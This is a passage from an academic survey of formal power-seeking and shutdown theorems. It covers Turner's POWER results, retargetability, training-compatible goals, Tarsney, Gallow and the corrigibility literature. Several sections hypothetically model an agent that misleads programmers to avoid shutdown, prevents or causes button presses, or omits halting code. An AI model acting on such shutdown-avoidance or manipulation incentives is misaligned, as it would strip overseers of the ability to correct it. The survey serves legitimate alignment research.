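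### When more POWER is not the better choice

Optimal agents don't always seek POWER, even though POWER is defined as an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in which rewards are uniformly distributed and γ approaches 1. Going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, but north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions.

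A simple layout gives the same numbers. North-east of the start is a junction that leads to two absorbing states, A and B. North is a lobby where the agent can stay forever or continue to the junction. The agent can end in three states from the lobby but only two from the junction, which gives 3/4 and 2/3. But an agent whose favourite state is A or B has no reason to go through the lobby. North is the better choice only when the lobby has the highest reward of the three, which happens a third of the time.

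A critic's example of a one-way street with four parking places shows the problem more clearly. A car can stay where it is or drive on, but it can't go back. When γ is near 1, POWER at the four places is 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, so the car keeps the most POWER by staying at the first place. That is optimal for only a quarter of reward functions. For the rest, the car should drive on to the place with the highest reward, even though this leaves it with fewer options.

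Even when the two quantities rank two roads the same way, the gap between the roads can be much larger in one quantity than in the other. Suppose one road leads to 99 absorbing states and another to 999. With uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is nearly the same on both roads, at 0.99 and 0.999, but the second road leads to the best state for about 91% of reward functions.

This counts against POWER as a complete account of instrumental convergence. The informal thesis is that agents pursue power because it is useful for their goals, but POWER can be higher in a state that most goals give no reason to visit. The link does hold at a fork where each branch leads to final states that the other can't reach and one branch has more of them. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. So the theorems support the claim that agents tend to seek POWER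 at certain forks, but not that they seek it everywhere.

### How many states is shutdown?

The shutdown theorem treats being switched off as a single state. Suppose there is one shutdown state and three other absorbing states, with independent, identically distributed rewards and γ near 1. Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal for 1/4 of reward functions.

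A more detailed description of the same robot has six shutdown states, because the robot can switch itself off in any of three rooms with its battery full or empty. If each has its own independent reward, shutdown is optimal for 6/9 of reward functions, since six of the nine absorbing states are now shutdown states. If one door leads to the three other states and another leads to shutdown, the added detail also raises POWER behind the shutdown door from 1/2 to 6/7, which is more than the 3/4 behind the first door.

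The robot is the same under both descriptions, and the theorems hold for both. If the six shutdown states always had the same reward, the share would return to 1/4. But the count over rearrangements includes goals that assign a higher reward to being off in the kitchen than to being off in the hall, and it gives them the same weight as any others. Whoever lists the states therefore decides which differences can affect the reward. Turner and colleagues wanted their results to hold without assumptions about goals, but the state description introduces one.

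The Pac-Man example shows the same problem. The game-over state displays the final positions on the board, so dying in a different corner is a different state. The theorem is therefore about avoiding one particular death, and some of the thousands of alternatives to dying now are presumably later deaths.

In a slightly richer model, a robot can arrange a room in three ways and end up on or off in each, which gives six final states. While the robot is on, it can rearrange the room or switch itself off. Once off, it can do nothing. If it switches off at once, the room stays as it is, and that final state is best for only 1/6 of reward functions. But the robot is off in three of the six final states, so for half of all reward functions it should switch itself off eventually. The result can therefore still support the claim that an agent with a random goal has good reason to resist shutdown before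 it has finished its work, but not the claim that it has a general reason to stay on forever.

### Dreamland

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the dependence on state descriptions to pose a dilemma. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave but where it can move from any state to any other in one step. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain copies of everything the agent could do in either room. By the second theorem, entering Dreamland then tends to be optimal. Thorstad lets its states stand for harmless internal activities, such as counting sheep.

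Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. Thorstad says designers could then easily remove the danger by telling their AI systems about Dreamland and letting them go there. Or defenders could reply that an intelligent agent would notice how similar the states of Dreamland are and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means no longer relying on counts of states. If a large Dreamland deserves no more attention than a single shutdown state, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from a model having only one shutdown state.

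The best objection to the proposed remedy is that adding states to a diagram is much easier than building Dreamland. A computer that counts sheep needs electricity, and people outside can cut off the power, so an agent that cared about its sheep would have reason to care about those people. This objection seems right, but it also applies to the original model, because people can switch a machine back on and so a real shutdown isn't strictly absorbing either.

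A better defence is to accept that states shouldn't all count separately, and to give a reason for grouping them. Most goals that people would give an AI system concern the outside world, such as delivering parcels or curing a disease. All ways of counting sheep are equally useless for such a goal, while an agent that keeps acting can still bring about outcomes that satisfy the goal to different degrees. This restores a plausible argument for avoiding shutdown. But the argument now depends on a claim about which goals AI systems will have, and the count over rearrangements adds little to it.

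Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion, drawing on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that showing agents will seek power in a worrying way requires substantial assumptions about their motives. The Dreamland dilemma succeeds against the claim that the structure of an environment is enough to make agents avoid shutdown. It leaves open whether the AI systems people actually build will avoid shutdown.

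### From avoiding shutdown to seizing power

Thorstad also objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power requires what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue some goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A theorem about avoiding shutdown shows at most that an agent already pursuing goals in this way would resist being stopped.

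The fact that power is useful to an AI system does not show that the system would accept any harm to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The definition of POWER also does not distinguish between good and bad uses of it. An agent that wants to save the whales has reason to put itself in a good position to save them. Gallow points out that disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

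The paper makes a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Their models contain a single agent, and people can appear only as part of the environment that determines what happens next, so they have no POWER to lose.

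A defender can add that avoiding shutdown matters even if the agent has no plan to take over. Designers make mistakes, and shutdown is one of the main ways to correct them. If an agent with slightly wrong goals prevents its own shutdown, the mistake may become a lasting one. Thorstad himself regards shutdown avoidance as an important part of the larger argument. But the conclusion that such a mistake would permanently disempower humanity requires further premises about the agent's capabilities and about how badly its goals conflict with ours, which the 2021 theorems don't provide.

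### Do rearranged goals predict an actual agent?

The remaining objection concerns the word "most". Thorstad imagines an agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to everything else, so it will shut itself down. Many rearrangements of its values would favour one of the two rooms, but the agent acts on the values it has. Predicting anything from the rearrangements requires assuming that the agent could easily have had one of them instead.

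He finds this implausible for agents that learn their values. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but the two assignments were never equally likely. If he adds the options of blackmail and murder, valued at −150 and −500, helping has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 rearrangements, but the extra options don't make him more likely to commit a crime.

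This seems a decisive objection to reading the count as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so not every rearrangement is equally likely. They add that it may still be hard to find rearrangements that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner later tried to strengthen this reply by considering how simple different goals are. Suppose a short program computes a reward function that favours shutdown. A slightly longer program can compute the same function and then swap the rewards so that the result favours survival. So if simpler reward functions are more probable, there is a limit to how much rarer those that favour survival can be. This guarantee is weak, however. If describing the swap takes 15 bits, goals favouring survival are only guaranteed to be at least about 1/33,000 as probable as the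 others. Turner thought the true figure was probably much higher, but he did not prove it.

A different reply is that Thorstad's example works because we already know a good deal about how people come to have decent values, whereas the two sides dispute how reliably training gives AI systems such values. As evidence, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that training can instil more than a crude objective, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do if it could carry out such a plan.

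Both sides therefore need a theory of which goals training produces. Later theorems address this by covering either decision procedures that designers can redirect towards different goals, or only the goals that fit an agent's training.

### Turner's later assessment

Turner at first drew strong conclusions from these results. The 2021 paper states that they don't prove superintelligent AI will seek power. But in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner wrote that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most agents' goals conflict with ours. He also predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

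Richard Ngo, posting online as ricraz, made the more basic objection that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study. He argued that in anything like the real world, the optimal policy is impossibly complex and would take infinite computing power to find. He also argued that people don't need to know the optimal way to play StarCraft to be sure that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, won't take over the world. Turner replied that studying the optimum is a useful simplification, and that if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent agent can see it too, even if its policy isn't optimal.

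He later added a note to one of his comments in that exchange, saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. In May 2023 he described his earlier presentation of the theorems as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", mainly because trained policies aren't optimal and a reward function isn't the agent's goal. During training, rewards mostly determine how the network's parameters change, and any resulting goals may be quite different from "get more reward".

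Turner criticizes the definitions that identify an intelligent agent with an optimal policy and its goal with a reward function. He hardly criticizes the definition of POWER. He still thinks the theorems may be informative about a system that plans to achieve its own internal goals, but applying them to a trained network would first require showing that the network works that way.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, notes that the theorems cover most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, not all of them, and that they suggest incentives to seek power are typical without proving that any particular goal produces one. Clark also cites Turner's warning against inferring the behaviour of trained policies from that of optimal ones, and treats it as an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as a cost. This is a fair account of what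 Turner and colleagues proved, but applying it to a real machine still requires deciding how many states count as being switched off.

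## Other formalizations of power-seeking

The 2021 theorems assume that agents act optimally, that each state has its own reward, and that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Other researchers started from the same informal claim, that agents with very different goals tend to seek power, but formalized it differently, and their theorems don't all reach the same conclusion.

### Taking resources from regions an agent doesn't value

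In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an older model that uses resources instead of power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes it in detail. In this model, the universe consists of separate regions. The agent assigns a utility to the state of each region, adds these utilities up, and decides at each step where to spend resources and what to do there.

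Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, can get more resources out of it than it puts in, and could use the extra resources to raise its total utility elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. If the agent cares about the region, but the region's state can change its utility by at most c, the same holds whenever the utility gained elsewhere exceeds c.

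This theorem describes what an agent with given values will do, rather than averaging over goals, and Thorstad replies that people choose the values. If designers assign a high weight to the region where humans live, the agent will move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a powerful agent's preferences to be largely unrelated to human ones, but the theorem holds whether or not that separate premise is true.

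### Retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) still counts rearrangements but no longer requires optimality. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces outcomes with certain probabilities. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying now and surviving. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if every setting that makes A more likely than B has n rearrangements that make B more likely than A. These rearrangements must be among the settings under consideration, and they must all be different, even when they come from different starting settings.

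The theorem then follows by counting. Each setting that favours A corresponds to n settings in the same orbit that favour B, and no two settings that favour A share any of these, so every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as favour A.

Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If he maximizes utility and prefers death, swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit keeps him alive, so he is 2-retargetable from death to survival. An agent that picks the outcome with the lowest utility is also retargetable. An agent can be retargetable without using utilities at all, for example if its only setting is a number from 1 to 6 and it dies if the number is 1. An agent that dies whatever its setting is not retargetable.

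The theorem can therefore cover procedures that learn. Suppose a learning algorithm plays the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and can explore the first four rooms, and the reward depends only on which items the player holds at the end. The algorithm can get a key without leaving the first room, but must leave to get a sword. It learns to stay if the key is worth more, and to leave if the two values are swapped. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for playing games, can't learn to leave the first room under any such reward, so it can't be retargeted in this way. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable. Retargetability is easier to investigate than optimality, because researchers can train a system with several different rewards and see whether its behaviour changes.

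The drawback of the wider scope is that "seek" no longer means much. An agent that ignores its setting and picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random survives two times out of three, so it also "tends to seek power", even though it isn't seeking anything in the ordinary sense.

The conclusion also depends on whether rewards are rearranged among final outcomes or among actions. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless the first move is down. If rewards are assigned to final outcomes, most settings favour moving down, because survival leads to many more outcomes. If they are assigned to the five possible first moves, most settings favour one of the other four, and the player dies. The same theorem covers both cases. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second kind, retargetability over actions, less worrying but also less useful in practice.

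Applying the theorem to a real AI system therefore requires finding out what a change in its training would redirect. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, but they say this is speculation. Thorstad objects that this conjecture goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own argument, and he seems right.

### Goals compatible with training

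*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) distinguishes the reward function used in training from the goal the agent learns. It represents the learned goal as another reward function, and calls the goal training-compatible if the trained agent's behaviour in the states it visited during training is optimal for that goal.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible with that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

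Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and every state it can reach is also new. Rearranging the rewards of unvisited states doesn't affect the rewards received in training, so they conclude that the rearranged goals are still compatible. This holds if the agent tried every action in every state it visited during training. But if an untried door led to an unvisited state, moving a large reward behind the door could make opening it optimal, and the rearranged goal would no longer fit the agent's behaviour.

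The main step swaps the shutdown state and a recurrent state, which is one the agent can keep returning to. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Let r be that reward, q the reward in the recurrent state, and V the expected discounted number of visits to the recurrent state, counted from the next step. If the agent can get there in two steps and then stay forever, V = γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is greater than 1 when γ is above 1/2.

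If shutdown is optimal, then r ≥ qV, so r > q when V > 1. After the swap, the recurrent state is worth at least rV and shutdown is worth only q, so the agent keeps running. Each of the n suitable recurrent states gives a different swap. Ignoring ties, the retargetability theorem then implies that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit, which is at least 90% when n = 9.

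The proof has a small gap because Krakovna and Kramar allow rewards of zero. If r and q are both 0, r isn't greater than q and the swap changes nothing. Requiring positive rewards fixes this.

Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among their simplifying assumptions, and this assumption can determine whether the agent avoids shutdown. Suppose all rewards lie between 1 and 2, γ is 0.9, and the agent must either shut down now or run forever. Counting from the next step, shutdown is worth at most 2 and running at least 10, so running is optimal however the rewards are arranged. If 3 is subtracted from every reward, the rewards lie between −2 and −1. Shutdown is then worth at least −2 and running at most −10, so shutdown is optimal however the rewards are arranged. In the 2021 model, an agent that is off keeps collecting the reward for being off, so subtracting 3 would not change which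 option is optimal.

They also assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the compatible goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training would then have no influence on behaviour in new states. He imagines someone who has learned not to steal and comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. If all compatible goals were equally likely, she would be as likely to steal it as to walk away, but what she has learned applies to albino snakes too. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations and use them in new ones, though not perfectly.

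This objection defeats the assumption of equal likelihood, and the CoinRun result supports the objection. On new levels, the agent followed a simple but wrong rule it had learned in training. Learned systems do generalize, but what they do when someone tries to shut them down depends on which rule they carry over, and the theorem doesn't cover that. Thorstad himself accepts that systems may get too little experience of shutdown requests in training.

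Clark concludes that Krakovna and Kramar have replaced one idealization, optimality, with another, training-compatibility. The replacement is only partial, because their agent still acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned.

### Power as a set of available lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) wants a result that doesn't depend on discounted rewards or a particular environment. He uses finite decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes. Every strategy produces a lottery, which gives a probability for each outcome, so a position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from.

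His agents maximize expected utility and have random utility functions. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't affect how likely a utility function is, that no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and that an agent almost surely doesn't value all outcomes equally. He does not assume that the utilities are independent or uniformly distributed.

Suppose someone ranks positions by power, and an agent must choose between two of them. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence, each of which must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions:

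- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the higher one.
- Absolute: it chooses the higher one with probability 1.

He then compares four ways of ranking positions by power:

- Inclusion: the higher position offers every lottery that the lower one does, and at least one more. This ranking is strictly convergent.
- Interiority: the lower position's lotteries lie entirely inside the higher position's set, away from its boundary. This is absolutely convergent.
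- Permuted inclusion: inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes. This is only weakly convergent.
- Permuted interiority: interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes. This is strictly convergent.

Inclusion works because extra lotteries never make an agent worse off, and for some utility functions an extra lottery is the best one. If the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, every agent gains, because it can start from its best lottery in the smaller set and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving the larger set.

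Permuted inclusion is weaker because an extra option may be useless to the agents who would need it. Suppose going up gives three outcomes the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down gives more power. But every agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it has the opposite preference, and these preferences are equally likely.

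Interiority is very demanding. If there is even one outcome whose probability the agent can't affect, its set of lotteries is flat and has no interior, so no other position ranks below it in this sense. Tarsney overlooks this in an appendix example about permuted interiority, where the agent can choose only between two of at least four outcomes, though a different example would support the same claim.

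To apply inclusion to survival, Tarsney assumes that a living agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing, which he calls an idealization. This requires that being dead and being alive but idle lead to the same outcomes, and they don't for an agent that cares whether it is switched off. The 2021 theorems have the same difficulty over how many states count as shutdown.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all positions can be even weakly convergent if a strictly higher rank must mean a strictly higher probability. An example with four outcomes illustrates his proof. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three get probability 1/3 each. In another position, it can raise any one outcome to 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

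An agent that gives one outcome utility 0 and the others 1 prefers to rule out the bad one, since this gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that gives one outcome 1 and the others 0 prefers to make the good one more likely, since this gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Some permitted distributions consist almost entirely of agents close to the first type, and others almost entirely of agents close to the second. Any ranking of the two positions, including a tie, therefore conflicts with some permitted distribution.

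POWER assigns every state a number, but only relative to a chosen distribution of goals. In this example, if the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average best value is exactly 0.6 in both positions. Under other distributions, either position can have the higher average.

The positive results are more informative when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whether it is easy or hard to please, so there is no need to compare different kinds of power. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, but the agent still has to consider the risk. If its best outcome is worth 1, a failed attempt 0, and not trying v, it should try only if the chance of success is greater than v. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict less in a world like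 ours, where no one comes close to absolute power and seeking it usually carries great risks.

### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) also starts from random goals but reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. Each number is drawn independently at random from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average.

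In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to choose either, even if one means survival and the other destruction. Her preference depends on the sum of (P_A − P_B) × D over all possible worlds, where D is how much she values a world and P_A and P_B are its probabilities under the two acts. The differences in probability add up to zero, so the average value of D, which is the same for every world, cancels out, and the sum is as likely to be positive as negative.

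With three or more acts, Sia leans towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose one act is certain to lead to one world, while each of two others leads to one of four worlds with equal probability, and all nine worlds are different. If D follows a normal distribution, the expected value of the first act varies twice as much as that of the other two, because averaging over four worlds evens out good and bad. The first act is therefore more often the best of the three, and Sia chooses it about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

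Gallow finds two more biases, one towards keeping the agent's present desires and another towards acts that give the agent more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

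Gallow's results and Tarsney's are compatible. Suppose a robot must choose between Off and On, and On leads to a single lottery that the robot can't influence. If its desires are random in Gallow's sense, it chooses On half the time. If On instead lets it choose between A and B, and the three outcomes (Off, A and B) have independent, identically distributed utilities, it chooses On two-thirds of the time. Staying alive usually brings further choices, so the single-choice model leaves out the main reason for thinking survival useful, which Gallow's result about later choices takes into account.

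But he denies that having more choices is the same as having power. A larger menu takes more time to read, and other people may resent the person who has it. In Tarsney's framework, these drawbacks would have to be part of the outcomes, and then the larger menu might no longer include everything on the smaller one.

Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, in the 2021 model, some states have high POWER even though most goals give the agent no reason to visit them.

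### Where the definitions agree

| Concept | Formal definition | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Normalized average of the best future reward from a state | A state with a copy of another's options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions | All rearrangements of rewards count equally |
| Resource extraction | Getting more resources out of a region than the agent puts in | Optimal agents do this in regions they don't value, if they can use the gain elsewhere | For a threat to humans, the agent gives their region too little weight |
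| Retargetability | n distinct rearrangements turn a setting that favours A into one that favours B | At least n times as many settings favour B | Changing the setting redirects outcomes, not just actions |
| Training-compatible goal | A reward function that makes behaviour in training optimal | At least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit avoid shutdown, leaving ties aside | Compatible goals are equally likely and rewards are never negative |
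| Available lotteries | Sets of lotteries compared by inclusion or interiority, with or without relabelling | Agents tend to choose larger sets in most of these senses, but no such ranking covers every pair | No outcome is more likely than another to have a given utility |
| Random desires | Independent, symmetric values for possible worlds | Even odds between two acts, with a bias towards more choices later | Sia's value for one world reveals nothing about her value for another |

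Turner and colleagues, Tarsney and Gallow use different models, but all find that an agent with unknown goals tends to keep its options open in at least some kinds of choice. This is good evidence that the tendency doesn't come from discounting or another feature specific to Markov decision processes. It is weaker evidence about real AI systems, because all three treat possible outcomes alike when nothing is known about the agent. If training heavily favours some goals, all three could be wrong in the same way.

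These definitions don't rank the same pairs of positions, so they also agree much less closely than the definitions of computability, which logicians proved to be equivalent.

A tendency to keep options open does not imply a tendency to take options away from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested. By his definition, each of them has absolute power over the pizza without taking any power from the others.

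## Theorems that say agents will resist shutdown

In the power-seeking theorems, shutdown is one of many states that an agent can enter or avoid, and nobody in the model asks the agent to shut down. In a separate line of work, the model includes a person with a shutdown button, and the question is what an agent would do about the button before anyone presses it.

### What a corrigible agent must do

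Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though most goals give it a reason not to. They begin with four informal requirements. A corrigible system:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
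- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They then narrow the question to a shutdown button, which they treat as a small model of correction in general. Here they set five requirements for the agent's utility function U:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
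2. U gives it no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives it an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N, the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to state their own goals.

Later papers cite these requirements but don't always use the same list. Thorstad labels the four informal requirements S1 to S4, while Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, labels the five narrower ones S1 to S5, so S3 is about repairing a broken button in Thorstad's paper and about not pressing a working one in Nayebi's. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives only the first four of the five. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean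 Utilities* (2025) has a three-part version in which the agent's BLOCK and CAUSE actions set the shutdown variable directly, so interfering with the button is the same as interfering with shutdown.

Nayebi's paraphrase also changes the second requirement. Its label still mentions incentives, but the wording only requires that the agent not stop humans from pressing the button. An agent that wants to destroy the button but can't reach it meets this version and fails the original. Soares and colleagues say it seems unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot.

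### The price of being switched off

In the 2015 model, the agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility function is U_N if they haven't pressed it and U_S if they have. In the simplest version, U_S equals a constant c if the agent then shuts down and is lower if it doesn't, so an agent that sees a press will always shut down. The difficulty arises with the first action, which can influence whether anyone presses the button.

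Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. By misleading the programmers, the agent can reduce this chance to 0.1, but the effort lowers the value of its work to 9. Its expected utilities are:

- honest work: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c
- misleading the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

The agent gains by misleading them whenever c is below 7.75. If it could spend the same effort on raising the chance of a press to 0.9, it would expect 0.9 + 0.9c, and would gain by doing so whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that actions of these two kinds always have such thresholds. The less effort manipulation takes, the narrower the safe range between the thresholds, and if it takes none, the range shrinks to c = 10.

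Setting c too high can make the agent want to be switched off. If it can't reach the button itself, it might deliberately do damage so that the programmers press it.

These two theorems rest on a formal description of manipulation as an action that lowers U_N and changes the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues say this description is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, an agent might work harder to ensure that a system it builds obeys shutdown commands. This might reassure the programmers, who might then not press the button. The agent's action lowers U_N and makes a press less likely, but it is what the programmers would want. The theorems therefore hold for all actions of this form, but they are results about manipulation only when the action is manipulative.

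### Utility indifference and its failures

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The threat doesn't prevent betrayal, since the AI can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

Soares and colleagues build a version of this proposal for the shutdown button. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

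f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

Here E is the expected value under the stated conditions. The correction cancels what the agent expects from U_S and replaces it with what the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The overall value of a is therefore E[U_N | not pressed, a], however likely a press is.

In the earlier example, honest work is now worth 10 and misleading the programmers is worth 9, so the agent works honestly. The agent will never give up any U_N to change the chance that someone presses the button. It still shuts down when someone does, because the correction is already fixed by then and can't affect its choice of second action.

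However, the same theorem also implies that the agent will give up nothing to keep itself or its creations easy to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. Code that halts the machines when someone presses the button takes slightly longer to write, so the agent's work is worth 9.99 with that code and 10 without it. Even if U_S assigns −1,000 to an emergency in which the machines keep running, the correction compensates the agent for all of that loss. The agent therefore compares only 9.99 with 10 and leaves out the halting code, which violates the fourth requirement.

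In the second failure, U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. It behaves as if arranging its own shutdown after bad news would prevent the bad news. For the same reason, it would remove an existing arm that pressed the button after heads.

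The coin example doesn't contradict the theorem. The proof shows that the agent won't give up score to influence the button, but building the arm raises the agent's score, so the formal test doesn't count it as manipulative. Soares and colleagues found this gap in their definition by thinking of a case that it misclassified.

They suggest that the coin problem might be fixed by reasoning about what would happen if the button were not pressed, instead of conditioning on it not being pressed. They think the machinery problem is harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the proposal. Carey found a related weakness in a simpler version, which compensates the agent for shutting down with whatever utility it would have expected once it reached the button. The agent lets itself be shut down if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but it avoids the button if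 doing so brings even a trivial benefit, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

Soares and colleagues prove that particular constructions fail, but they don't prove that no utility function meets all five requirements. They say only that it seems possible that no simple combination of U_N and U_S will work. They also doubt that the requirements are clear enough. The fourth asks the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour and the fifth asks it to maximize U_N "otherwise", but neither specifies how much U_N the agent should give up to meet the fourth. "As much as necessary" is a bad answer, because the agent might spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

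The meaning of "shut down" is also open. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the shutdown button, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely would keep parts of the agent running for days. The simple model avoids this problem by assuming a given list of the actions that count as shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate the agent's decision to obey from the event of shutdown, which requires that any subagents have also stopped. They also judge success by whether people can expect to end up no worse than zero on their own utility scale, which is a different target from obedience.

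### Thornley's first theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) aims to cover agents that don't maximize a utility function. His problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The problem doesn't include repairing the button or controlling successors.

The agent in his first theorem has three options, Prevent, Leave and Press (he calls the last one Cause). Prevent makes the shutdown button less likely to be pressed than Leave does, and Press makes it more likely. The options affect nothing else. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise it keeps running.

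Suppose the chance of a press is 0.1 under Prevent, 0.5 under Leave and 0.9 under Press, and the agent values running at 10 and being shut down at 4. The expected values are:

- Prevent: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4
- Leave: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7
- Press: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

This agent chooses Prevent. If the values of running and shutdown are swapped, it chooses Press. Leave is among the best options only if the two values are equal, in which case all three options are equally good.

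Thornley proves the same result without assigning numbers to outcomes. In his framework the agent compares lotteries over complete histories of states and actions. The theorem has six conditions:

1. Whether the agent prefers one lottery to another doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. The agent thinks at least one step ahead, and evaluates an action by predicting what it would then choose or receive.
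3. If two histories differ only in whether the agent tried to interfere with the button, the agent is indifferent between them.
4. If the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
5. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

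He also assumes throughout that an agent never takes an action if it strictly prefers another that is available.

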